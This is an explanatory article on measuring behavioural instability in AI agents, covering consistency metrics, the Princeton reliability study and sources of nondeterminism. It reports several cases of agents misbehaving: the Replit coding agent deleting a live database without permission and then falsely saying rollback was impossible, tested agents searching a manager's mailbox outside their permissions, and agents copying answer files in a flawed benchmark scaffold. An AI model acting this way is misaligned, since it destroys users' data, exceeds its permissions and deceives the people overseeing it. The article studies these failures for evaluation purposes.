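# Measuring behavioural instability in AI agents before they fail in deployment

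## What behavioural instability is and why averages hide it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, calling a tool such as a search engine or a database, and reading the result before choosing again. An agent given the same task twice often behaves differently each time. It may take different steps, use many times as much computing, or reach a different answer, and its behaviour may also change over weeks of use. Behavioural instability is a general term for these variations. It matters because companies now let agents issue refunds, change bookings and edit live databases, and because instability detected before an agent causes damage could serve as a warning.

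The usual way of testing agents gives little information about behavioural instability. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme, and evaluators commonly run each task once and report the share of successes. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that this average measures what a system is capable of but not how dependably it will perform. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran every task five times on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose a good deal over that period, but a composite reliability score, which depends partly on how far repeated runs agree, rose only a little.

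### One task, step by step

One of the benchmarks in that study, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline. Suppose a simulated customer asks for a refund. The model receives the message, the airline's policy and a list of tools. It asks for a booking number, checks the customer's identity, uses a tool to look up the booking, and checks the fare type and date against the policy. It then calls the refund tool or declines, and tells the customer. τ-bench marks the attempt by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one.

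The scaffold is the software around the model, which supplies the instructions, the tools, the memory and the loop. Two agents with the same model and different scaffolds can therefore behave quite differently. A run is one complete attempt at the task, and its trajectory is the ordered record of its actions, tool results and messages. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) divides a trajectory into steps, each made of a thought (a passage of written reasoning), an action and an observation (whatever the tool returns). Steps can be used to describe how early in a run something happened.

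### Three forms of instability

Run-to-run variance is the difference between runs of the same task by the same agent under nominally identical conditions. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that approves a refund request on three attempts and denies the identical request on two. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in real business software, a model scored zero in one run and 19 out of 28 points in another. Two successful runs may also call the tools in a different order or differ fiftyfold in cost.

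Premature convergence means settling on an interpretation, plan or answer before the evidence warrants it, so that useful revision stops. Mehta and Datta call this premature commitment, and apply the term only when settling early prevents a revision worth making. An agent that settles early on the right interpretation therefore doesn't count. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) describes a common way this problem starts. Given an ambiguous request, a model assumes one interpretation without asking, and later steps build on the mistake. In the refund task, the customer might have two bookings and the agent might work on whichever it found first.

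Drift is a lasting change in the distribution of an agent's behaviour, beyond ordinary run-to-run variance. An agent that declines a fifth of one type of claim in March and almost half in June has probably drifted, provided the samples are large enough to rule out chance. The cause might be a new model version, an edited instruction, or material accumulated in the agent's memory.

Researchers use the word "drift" in different ways, which makes the literature easy to misread. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, defines it as progressive degradation over extended interactions, which excludes neutral changes and improvements. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) applies it to differences between repeated answers to one prompt, which is run-to-run variance. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, use it to mean that an agent steps outside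 its permissions during a single run.

None of the three forms implies another, as the refund agent can show:

- Variance alone: the agent reads the whole policy every time, and approves a borderline claim in 60% of runs this month and 60% next month.
- Premature convergence alone: in every run, all year, the agent takes the first booking it finds and never looks at the second.
- Drift alone: the agent weighs all the evidence and approves a certain claim every time until a model update, then weighs the same evidence and denies it every time.

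### Two agents with the same score

Suppose two agents attempt a benchmark of 100 tasks. Agent A always solves the same 90 tasks and always fails the other 10. Agent B solves any task with probability 0.9, independently on each run. Both have a success rate of 90%, so one pass through the benchmark will usually not tell them apart, but repeated passes will.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
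| Successes in one pass | exactly 90 | around 90, mostly between 84 and 96 |
| Tasks failed in both of two passes | 10 | about 1 |
| Tasks solved in ten runs out of ten | 90 | about 35 |
| Tasks solved at least once in ten runs | 90 | practically all 100 |

The figure of 35 comes from raising 0.9 to the tenth power, which gives 0.349. So a user who gives agent B the same task on ten working days has only a 35% chance of ten successes. With agent A, the same user gets either ten successes or ten failures, depending on the task.

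A little algebra shows where the difference goes when one takes the average. Write *p* for the chance that an agent solves a given task, and *m* for the mean of *p* over all tasks. The variance in the outcome of a single run on a randomly chosen task is *m*(1 − *m*), and it splits exactly into two parts:

*m*(1 − *m*) = mean of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p* between tasks

The left side is 0.09 for both agents. For agent A, every *p* is 0 or 1, so the first term on the right is zero and all of the 0.09 comes from differences between tasks. For agent B, every *p* is 0.9, so the second term is zero and all of the 0.09 comes from variation between runs of the same task. The success rate determines the total but not the split, which can be measured only by running the same task repeatedly.

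Rabanser and colleagues draw the same contrast and favour the agent that fails on a fixed and identifiable subset of tasks, because its developers can debug those tasks or put guardrails around them. An operator who has found agent A's ten bad tasks can send them to a person and trust the agent with the rest. That advantage depends on recognising the bad tasks, and deployment includes tasks that were not in the benchmark. A customer whose request is among the 10% that the agent fails gets the same wrong answer however often they ask, a pattern called "consistently wrong", and the agreement between runs may even look reassuring.

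The operator can recover from most of agent B's failures by running the task again, since three failures in a row happen only once in a thousand times, whereas retrying doesn't help with agent A. But retrying works only if something can detect the failure and someone can undo the action. A refund paid in error, for example, can't be undone by a retry because the money has already left the account.

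Real agents are mixtures, and some are close to agent A. Mehta and Datta ran Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, ten times on each of 100 questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark that requires looking things up. The model answered 64 questions correctly in all ten runs, 23 in none, and 13 in only some. *SaaS-Bench* reports a more extreme case, in which a model called Doubao scored 0.10 in all three of its runs on an expense-reimbursement task. Variance gives no warning of a failure like that, because the score was the same in every run.

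### How to score a warning

A warning sign is useful to the extent that it separates the runs that will fail from those that will succeed. Researchers often turn it into a score for each run, with higher meaning more suspicious, and then compute the score's AUROC (short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"). Despite the name, the quantity is simple. It is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen failed run above a randomly chosen successful one. Take five runs:

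| Run | Warning score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | failed |
| 2 | 0.6 | succeeded |
| 3 | 0.4 | failed |
| 4 | 0.3 | succeeded |
| 5 | 0.1 | succeeded |

Pairing each of the two failures with each of the three successes gives six pairs. Run 1 scores higher than all three successes, and run 3 scores higher than runs 4 and 5 but lower than run 2. The failed run scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A tie counts as half a correct pair. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Rabanser and colleagues use the agent's stated confidence as the score, so they count a pair as correct when the successful run has the higher confidence.

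Even with a good ranking, an operator must choose the score at which to stop a run. Stopping every run that scores above 0.5 would catch run 1, miss run 3, and interrupt run 2, which was going to succeed. AUROC also does not reflect how common failure is. If one run in a thousand fails, a score with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms.

A score can have a high AUROC without using any information from the run. For example, a score that is always high for agent A's ten bad tasks and low for all others has an AUROC of 1 for agent A and about 0.5 for agent B. Some studies therefore need within-task AUROC, which compares only runs of the same task by the same model.

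### Failed tasks and broken limits

So far, failure has meant task failure, a run that does not achieve what the user asked. A safety violation is a run that breaks a stated limit, for instance by acting without authorisation, whether or not the task succeeds. Pan and colleagues want any definition of failure to cover both. Rabanser and colleagues give an example of a run that completes the task but violates safety. An agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller was the account holder and no harm resulted, but anyone who guessed a reference could have avoided the check in the same way.

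Cao and colleagues measured task completion and overstepping separately. Each of their 648 test tasks offers a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut outside the agent's permissions, such as searching a manager's mailbox to improve a draft email. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the task in 92% of runs and overstepped in 57%. Only 40% of runs were both successful and within bounds, so an ordinary benchmark would count more than half of all runs as successes even though they contained a breach. Because the tasks were designed to tempt the agent, these rates don't estimate how often it would overstep in ordinary use. The repeated runs do show that an agent can break a limit quite consistently. On tasks where this model overstepped at least once in four runs, it did so in about 86% of runs on average.

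The other reason to keep the two apart is that failures differ in severity. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a high average score.

The best-known incident of this kind happened in July 2025 (the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page dates it to the 18th). Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a service that builds apps from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reported from his posts that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the working system. The data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence* report, a directive in the project's files required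 permission before any change, but the agent ran a database command without permission after the database had appeared empty. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he recovered the data. The app was a demonstration, though he estimated that he lost around 100 hours of work.

Of variance, premature convergence and drift, the sequence looks most like premature convergence, because the agent made one odd observation, interpreted it one way and ran an irreversible command. But the public record covers only a single run, mostly in Lemkin's own screenshots, so we can't tell whether the agent would have stopped to ask in a second run under the same conditions. The agent's messages after the deletion attributed the command to panic, but they are poor evidence of the cause because they are generated text from a system that also gave a false account of the backups.

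Testing and live use had shared one database, and Replit responded by starting to separate them. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, also promised a planning-only mode and, as NDTV reported, a refund and a postmortem. Separating the databases limits what a bad run in development can destroy, however variable the agent is.

### The early-warning argument

Rabanser and colleagues say that one of the field's open problems is finding signals that predict an agent's failure in real time, early enough for an operator to pause the run or roll it back. Behavioural instability is a natural candidate. The argument for it is rarely spelled out in full, but it seems to need five premises.

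The first premise is that evaluators can measure instability reproducibly. This means that two measurements of an unchanged agent give similar values, and a real change in the agent shifts the value by more than those two measurements differ.

Premise 2: Instability is associated with failure. Tasks or runs that show more of it fail more often than those that show less.

Premise 3: The instability appears early enough to act on. In the Replit case, that would mean before the database command.

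Premise 4: The link holds for safety violations as well as for task failures.

Premise 5 is that reruns, pauses and human reviews prompted by a warning prevent more harm than they cause by adding delay and expense and by interrupting runs that would have succeeded.

Conclusion: By measuring behavioural instability, operators can foresee and prevent failures of AI agents in deployment, including breaches of safety limits.

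Each premise needs its own evidence. A measure that compares finished runs could satisfy the first two premises but be useless for the third, because it can only be computed after the runs end. Without the fourth premise, the argument might still hold for task failure, but its conclusion would be narrower. The fifth needs an experiment in which someone intervenes, because even a strong correlation between instability and failure cannot show that intervening helps.

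## Measuring differences between runs of the same task

The first premise of the early-warning argument was that evaluators can measure instability reproducibly. Run-to-run variance is the easiest form of instability to test this on, because an evaluator only has to give the same agent the same task several times and compare the runs. Two runs can differ in their result, their cost, the actions the agent takes and the order of those actions, and each difference needs its own measure. Most of the measures below come from Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University.

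### Agreement on the result

Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs of a task succeed or fail together. Let *p̂* be the share of runs that succeed. The variance of the outcomes is *p̂*(1 − *p̂*), which is zero when all runs agree and reaches its largest possible value, 0.25, when half of them succeed. Rabanser and colleagues divide the variance by 0.25 and subtract the result from 1, which simplifies to a square:

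outcome consistency = 1 − *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) / 0.25 = (2*p̂* − 1)²

They then average the scores over tasks. If the refund agent handles a request correctly in three runs out of five, *p̂* is 0.6 and the score is 0.2² = 0.04. Four correct runs give 0.36, and five give 1. Zero correct runs also give 1, because the agent is consistently wrong.

Agent A's runs of a task always agree, so it scores 1 on every task. Agent B has a success rate of 0.9 on every task, so its true score is 0.8² = 0.64. Outcome consistency equals twice the probability that two runs of the same task agree, minus 1. Two runs by agent B both succeed with probability 0.81 and both fail with probability 0.01, so they agree 82% of the time, and 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64. A score of 0 means that two runs agree half the time, as two fair coin tosses would.

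Outcome consistency partly depends on raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent with an average success rate of *m* cannot have a true score below (2*m* − 1)². This minimum is 0.81 at both 95% and 5% accuracy. An agent can therefore look consistent simply because it nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

Few runs also push the score upwards. Suppose an agent's true success rate on a task is *p* and the evaluator makes *K* independent runs. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. The average of 2*p̂* − 1 is 2*p* − 1, and its variance is 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*, so

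expected score = (2*p* − 1)² + 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*

A task with *p* = 0.5 has a true consistency of zero, but with five runs the expected score is 0 + 1/5 = 0.2. Going through the possible results confirms it:

| Successes in five runs | Probability | Score | Probability × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 2/32 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| 1 or 4 | 10/32 | 0.36 | 0.1125 |
| 2 or 3 | 20/32 | 0.04 | 0.0250 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.2000 |

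The bias depends on the number of runs, which makes uncorrected scores from different studies hard to compare. Agent B would score about 0.82 on average with two runs per task, 0.71 with five and 0.68 with ten, without any change in its behaviour. For an average score *S* from *K* runs per task, an evaluator can remove the bias by computing (*KS* − 1)/(*K* − 1). With five runs, agent B's 0.712 becomes (3.56 − 1)/4 = 0.64. The correction makes sense only for averages over many tasks, since on a single task it can give a negative number.

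### At least one success, or nothing but successes

Two other summaries are common, and they answer different practical questions. The chance of at least one success in *k* runs is pass@k. The chance that all *k* runs succeed is pass^k, for which Rabanser and colleagues cite the 2024 paper that introduced τ-bench. For a task with success rate *p*,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*  and  pass^k = *p*^*k*

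and an evaluator averages each over the tasks. For agent A both equal 0.90, whatever the value of *k*. For agent B, five runs give a pass@5 of 0.99999 and a pass^5 of 0.59.

Nobody knows *p* in practice, and putting the observed share *p̂* into these formulas introduces a bias again. A better method is to make more than *k* runs and look at every possible selection of *k* runs from them. Suppose three of five runs succeeded and *k* is 2. There are ten ways to choose two runs from five. Both runs succeeded in three of these pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.3, and at least one succeeded in nine, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.9.

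Pass@k suits work that someone can easily check before using it, such as a program with a good set of tests, because one correct attempt is enough. Pass^k suits an agent whose runs all take effect, such as one that pays refunds. Princeton's *Key Findings* describes the gap between the two measures as substantial for every model the team tested. An agent that fails every time scores zero on pass^k but well on outcome consistency.

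### Differences in route and cost

Runs that reach the same result can take different routes to it. Suppose the refund agent correctly approves one request in three runs of four actions each:

| Run | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | look up booking | read policy | pay refund | message customer |
| 2 | read policy | look up booking | pay refund | message customer |
| 3 | look up booking | look up booking | pay refund | message customer |

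The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares how often each action occurs and ignores the order. Write *P* and *Q* for the action frequencies in two runs and *M* for the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

where the sums run over the types of action. The result is 0 for identical frequencies and 1 for runs with no action in common. Runs 1 and 2 have identical frequencies, so their divergence is 0. Between runs 1 and 3, the share of booking look-ups changes from 0.25 to 0.5 and the share of policy readings from 0.25 to 0. The two averages are 0.375 and 0.125, the first sum comes to 0.104 and the second to 0.208, and half of each gives a divergence of 0.156.

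The edit distance (or Levenshtein distance) accounts for the order of actions. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer sequence gives a value between 0 and 1. Turning run 1 into run 2 takes two replacements, which gives 2/4 = 0.5. Turning run 1 into run 3 takes one, which gives 1/4 = 0.25.

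For both measures, consistency is 1 minus the measure's average value over all pairs of runs. The three refund runs score 0.90 for which actions the agent takes and 0.67 for their order. But neither score reflects what the actions do. Run 3 is closer to run 1 by edit distance than run 2 is, although the agent only swapped two harmless look-ups in run 2 and paid out money without reading the policy in run 3.

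Rabanser and colleagues define the measure with the divergence itself, whereas Princeton's *Methodology* page, in a version from March 2026, uses its square root. Runs 1 and 3 would score 0.84 by the published formula and 0.61 with the square root. The *Methodology* page also restricts both route measures to successful runs, on the grounds that failed runs may vary for unrelated reasons. That is sensible for describing how an agent works, but the scores then can't show whether failed runs took unusual routes.

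The usual measure of variation in resource use is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes) in one run and 50,000 in another. The mean is 25,500 and the standard deviation is 24,500, so the coefficient is 0.96. They average the coefficients for different resources, such as money, time and calls to outside services, and turn the average *c* into a score of *e*^(−*c*). Based on tokens alone, the example agent's score is 0.38. Two runs of 1,000 and 1,500 tokens would have a coefficient of 0.2 and a score of 0.82.

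### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to six models from OpenAI, four from Google and five from Anthropic, using two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps, and a program checks each answer against the correct one. They kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions.

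The team ran each task five times and set the temperature to zero wherever it could. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't offer that setting, so the team ran them with the provider's defaults. Some variance remains even at temperature zero because of the computing hardware and software.

The team also measured robustness, which is accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of every task, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs, they made tool calls fail with a set probability or changed the format of the data that the tools returned, for instance by writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM.

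Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Princeton's public dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. On GAIA, two of the newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were no more reliable than their predecessors.

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and the accuracy of the agent's stated confidence, so its flat trend reflects more than variance. Most models were already close to the ceiling on two of the three robustness measures, which left those measures little room to rise. Consistency had room to rise, but Rabanser and colleagues say that it improved little, so the consistency results support their conclusion more strongly than the overall score does.

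Outcome consistency on the dashboard ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. Correcting for the bias of using five runs would lower these values to about 0.44 and 0.84. The order of the agents would stay the same, because the same linear correction applies to all of them. The cost scores range from 0.68 to 0.81, which corresponds to typical swings of between a fifth and two fifths of the mean.

All 15 agents also scored higher for which actions they took (0.77 to 0.90) than for the order in which they took them (0.58 to 0.78). Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern and take it as a sign of unstable planning. However, no agent could have shown the opposite pattern with the published formula. Any change in the mix of actions also changes the sequence, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two runs can never exceed their normalised edit distance. Only the size of the gap is therefore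 informative. The gap would be better evidence if the formula used the square root of the divergence, which can exceed the edit distance (0.39 against 0.25 for runs 1 and 3).

Smaller models were also often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a problem. That is plausible, but low accuracy could produce part of the same pattern. On the dashboard, the least accurate agent (16.7%) has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while the lowest consistency score, 0.55, belongs to an agent that succeeds about half the time. A weak model's few successes also probably come from easy tasks, which can be solved in fewer ways. Testing the explanation about solution paths would require comparing smaller and larger models on tasks that both can solve.

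On GAIA, Rabanser and colleagues found that as questions became harder, outcome consistency rose steadily for some models and fell steadily for others. It was not lowest at medium difficulty, where an agent is least sure to succeed or to fail. The researchers attribute the rises to agents that fail hard questions every time. Cost became less predictable on hard questions for most models. In *ARIA*, Azevedo, Lima and Faria (2026) describe a system of agents that tests car infotainment screens. The stability of its verdicts also depended on how complex the test scenario was, but its detection of real faults was the same in every repeated run. A single consistency score for that system would not show that the verdicts its users most need were stable.

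Models cope with technical failures but do worse when instructions are reworded, which Rabanser and colleagues find counterintuitive. On the dashboard, robustness scores for paraphrased instructions range from 0.76 to 0.96. Rewording had a larger effect on GAIA than on τ-bench, perhaps because an agent that misreads an open question can run an entirely different web search.

In the test of technical failures, the team's software injected a fault into 20% of tool calls. According to their published pseudocode, it then retried each failed call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The probability that all three retries fail is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so only about 2% of all tool calls would have reached the agent as failures. This low failure rate may partly explain the near-perfect scores.

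Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do, and that they tried only one scaffold per benchmark. They also warn that temperature zero may overstate the reliability of agents that need a higher setting to reach their best accuracy. Another weakness is that the τ-bench results cover only 26 tasks. If one task goes from five successes to three, its score falls by 0.96, which lowers the τ-bench average by 0.037 but would lower the GAIA average by only 0.006. Small differences between agents on τ-bench may therefore be due to one or two tasks.

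### How the team corrected its formula

An earlier version of the study computed outcome consistency by dividing the variance by *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) instead of the current 0.25. It estimated the variance with the standard small-sample formula, which gives *K*/(*K* − 1) times the variance of the observed runs. With five runs, the ratio was therefore 5/4 for any task with mixed results. Subtracting this from 1 gave −0.25, which the software raised to zero, so a task with four successes scored the same as one with three.

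The old score was, in effect, the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. Agent B would have scored 0.59 (the chance of five successes or five failures in a row), compared with 0.71 under the new formula and a true value of 0.64. Four readers independently reported the mistake. Princeton attributes it to the small-sample estimate, but correcting the formula also required a fixed denominator of 0.25. With pass-or-fail results, the success rate completely determines the variance, so replacing the estimate alone would have made the ratio exactly 1, and every task with both successes and failures would still have scored zero.

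The upward bias remains in the current version because the team chose to describe the runs it had observed rather than estimate the agent's underlying success rate. This choice is defensible for ranking agents that each have five runs. It is less suitable for an operator who wants to know how an agent will behave next week, because that depends on the underlying rate.

*New Paper*, the team's earlier announcement, gave outcome consistency scores of 30% to 75%, well below the current range. The team has since added newer models and repaired its GAIA scaffold, so the formula is not the only reason for the difference. In the old scaffold, agents could open a file containing the correct answer, and some went straight to websites that hosted the answers. A missing software component also made the agent fail every task involving a spreadsheet. Both kinds of fault can artificially raise consistency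 by making an agent always succeed, when it copies the answer, or always fail, when it can't open a spreadsheet.

### Separating a change of actions from a change of order

*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, develops the route measures further. It distinguishes "composition drift", a change in which actions an agent takes, from "ordering drift", a change in their sequence. Both terms describe differences between runs, mostly runs of slightly different versions of a task, rather than a lasting change over time.

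Researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini in the Codex scaffold and the open model Kimi-K2 in the OpenHands scaffold, running each version of a task three times. Some versions only reworded the instruction. Others kept the same goal but changed the working environment, for example by reordering the columns of a database. The tasks came from three benchmarks, which cover fixing software bugs, transforming data and calling functions correctly.

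To compare two versions of a task, Raj and colleagues use a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. It starts from a similarity score between routes, which equals 1 for identical routes, and combines three averages:

discrepancy = similarity among original runs + similarity among altered runs − 2 × similarity between original and altered runs

Suppose the average similarity is 0.7 among the original runs, among the altered runs, and between the two groups. The agent's routes vary a good deal, but the discrepancy is 0.7 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.7 = 0, so the alteration made no difference. If the similarity between original and altered runs is only 0.5, the discrepancy is 0.4. The statistic subtracts the variation that would have occurred anyway, unlike a plain average of distances between original and altered runs. The similarity score is based on either the Jensen–Shannon divergence or a smoothed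 variant of the edit distance, because the ordinary edit distance doesn't always meet the method's mathematical conditions.

The bug-fixing tasks provide the clearest example. In one version, the agent had to fetch the bug description from a simulated issue tracker instead of receiving it in its instructions. Kimi-K2's success rate dropped to about 25%, with a wide margin of error. Its consistency was 0.93 for the choice of actions but 0.55 for their order, and GPT-5-mini's scores were 0.97 and 0.58. The caution about comparing the two scales applies here too, but with a gap this large, both agents probably used much the same tools as before in a different order.

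The function-calling tasks showed a different effect when they required XML, a markup language, instead of JSON. Kimi-K2 produced mismatched tags, and its accuracy fell to 0.1%. Consistency was low for both the choice of actions (0.60) and their order (0.57), and pass-or-fail results agreed in only 34.5% of comparisons. Random variation can't explain a figure that low over hundreds of tasks, since even coin tosses agree about half the time. The format change systematically turned successes into failures, so rerunning the agent would not have helped.

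Raj and colleagues also test the hypothesis that each agent is perfectly consistent, and reject it in many cases. The test adds little, because a single disagreement refutes perfect consistency. The size of the inconsistency and its position in the run are more useful. They measure the position by aligning pairs of routes and averaging how far along the edits fall. When the database columns were reordered, the average edit fell about a fifth of the way through GPT-5-mini's routes and almost halfway through Kimi-K2's.

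They regard early differences as mostly harmless exploration and late ones as a sign of unreliable execution. This seems reasonable for an agent that reads code before editing it, but it could be misleading for a refund agent, because the identity check comes near the beginning and skipping it is serious.

### When a different route matters

Many tasks have several good solutions, and an agent that uses more than one of them isn't malfunctioning. It may even be better at getting around obstacles than an agent that can follow only one plan. This is an objection to measuring routes at all, and Rabanser and colleagues accept much of it. They point out that a brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would be consistent but useless, and they suggest leaving route consistency out of the overall score where variety is welcome.

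For a more precise measure, Raj and colleagues propose grouping the runs by strategy and measuring consistency within each group. Suppose an agent solves a task six times, three times by one route and three times by another, with no variation within either. Of the 15 pairs of runs, the 6 that share a route have an edit distance of 0. If the other 9 each have a distance of 0.8, the ordinary consistency score is 1 − (9 × 0.8)/15 = 0.52, which makes the agent look erratic. The score within each group is 1, which correctly describes an agent that carries out two fixed plans.

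The method needs many runs per task to find the groups reliably, and five are too few. It also sorts routes by similarity, not quality, so if the refund agent regularly skipped the policy, those runs would form their own group and score well. Both teams' measures record only the type of action, so a $50 refund and a $500 refund count as the same step. When Raj and colleagues tried the grouping, they found this problem in two runs that called the same function with different settings, and they concluded that the field needs finer measures.

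A different order of steps is usually harmless if the steps only read information, as when the agent looks up the booking before or after the policy. Route variance matters when a rule requires a certain step or sequence, such as checking a customer's identity before opening the account. An evaluator should then check directly whether each run followed the rule. In two of the three refund runs, the agent read the policy before paying, and that fraction is more useful than any edit distance.

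Variance also matters when steps have effects that the final result doesn't show. An agent can change a flight by amending the booking, or by cancelling it and making a new one. Both routes can end with the same entry in the database, but if the agent cancels first, the passenger briefly has no seat and might not get it back. Rabanser and colleagues also note that varied routes make the agent's work harder for a person to review or undo, even when every result is correct.

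Harmless variation in routes could still be a useful warning if runs that take unusual routes fail more often. Route measures are also more practical to use in deployment than outcome consistency and pass^k, which require someone to mark each run as a success or a failure. There is usually no answer key in deployment, but the operator can always record the agent's actions and start comparing them with earlier runs before the agent finishes.

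## Finding the sources of variance and choosing the number of runs

An operator who compares a new run with earlier ones needs to know how much runs differ when the agent has not changed. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) sorts the causes of these differences by the part of the system where they arise. This is useful because a remedy for one cause often does nothing about the others.

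### Token sampling

A language model scores every token in its vocabulary, and software converts the scores into probabilities. A component called the decoder then chooses the next token. At temperatures above zero, it chooses at random using a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is determined by its starting state. This random choice, called sampling, is therefore the easiest source of variance to control. The same model, input, decoder settings and generator state produce the same tokens, as long as the arithmetic gives the same results.

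### Arithmetic and server load

Runs can differ even at temperature zero, where the decoder always takes the token with the highest score. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digit of the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Such errors usually have no effect, but they can reverse the ranking of two tokens with almost equal scores.

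The order of the additions varies because servers process requests from several customers in batches. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how the server splits up long sums, so the answer to a prompt can depend on how many other people are using the service. Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab identifying this as the main reason model services give varying answers. According to a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the company submitted one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different completions. When it used routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, the completions were all identical.

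Those routines are slow. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the first implementation reduced throughput by about 61.5% and a later one by about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which adding one request that needed a reproducible answer cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. Commercial services therefore have a reason not to offer reproducible answers by default.

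Caching, like batching, is a source of variance. Servers often store their calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them, which changes how many tokens they process in one pass. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect by sending every request alone and in a fixed order. Agents resend a growing conversation at each step, so the server has many chances to reuse stored calculations. The paper also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the software running the model changed.

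### Tools, websites and simulated users

An agent's input also includes retrieved documents, stored memories and the results of its tool calls. A web page may change between two runs, a database may hold a new row, or a service may time out. Hydari and Iqbal point out that no random seed can prevent these changes. An evaluator can instead use a snapshot of the database or replay recorded tool results. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) add the evaluation software as a source of variance, since its rules for retries and timeouts can turn a slow response into a failed run.

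A frozen environment is better for finding out whether a change to the agent made a difference, but worse for predicting how consistent the agent will be in deployment, where the pages change.

In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer. It may mention the booking number at once in one run and only when asked in another, so two runs can differ because of the customer rather than the agent. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) therefore kept the simulated customer fixed, set the temperature to zero and changed only the scaffold. GPT-4o's success rate varied by up to 0.267 between scaffolds. But each combination of model and scaffold was run only once on each of 15 tasks, so that difference amounts to four tasks. At success rates around one half, chance alone could produce a typical difference of up to 0.18 between two such scores. The same scaffold came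 last for all three models tested, which is stronger evidence of a real effect.

### Automated judges

When no program can check the result of a task, evaluators have a language model judge it. Judges differ in strictness, and a single judge may also mark the same work differently a second time. *CyclicJudge* (2026) measured these effects on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, and found that differences in strictness between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance of the benchmark score under the default settings. Rerunning the model doesn't reduce this variance, because the same judge marks every run.

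### From one token to a different outcome

An agent's loop can turn a tiny difference between runs into a large one. Once one token differs, the model computes all later tokens from different text. That text may contain a different tool call, which returns a different result that becomes part of the input for the next step.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, examined this on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems in real software projects. The agent changes the code, and automated tests check the result. They combined three open models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, one of them zero. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every task, producing 60,000 trajectories with 1.88 million tool calls.

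In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to extend the Paginator class in the web framework Django. The first 93 output tokens were identical. At token 94, one run continued with a plan to search for the class and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first agent then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, put its new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

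The example shows how a difference can spread, but it doesn't establish that the wording at token 94 caused the failure. The first agent found the right file and might have inserted the code correctly on another attempt. Restarting many runs from each of the two wordings and comparing their success rates would test this explanation.

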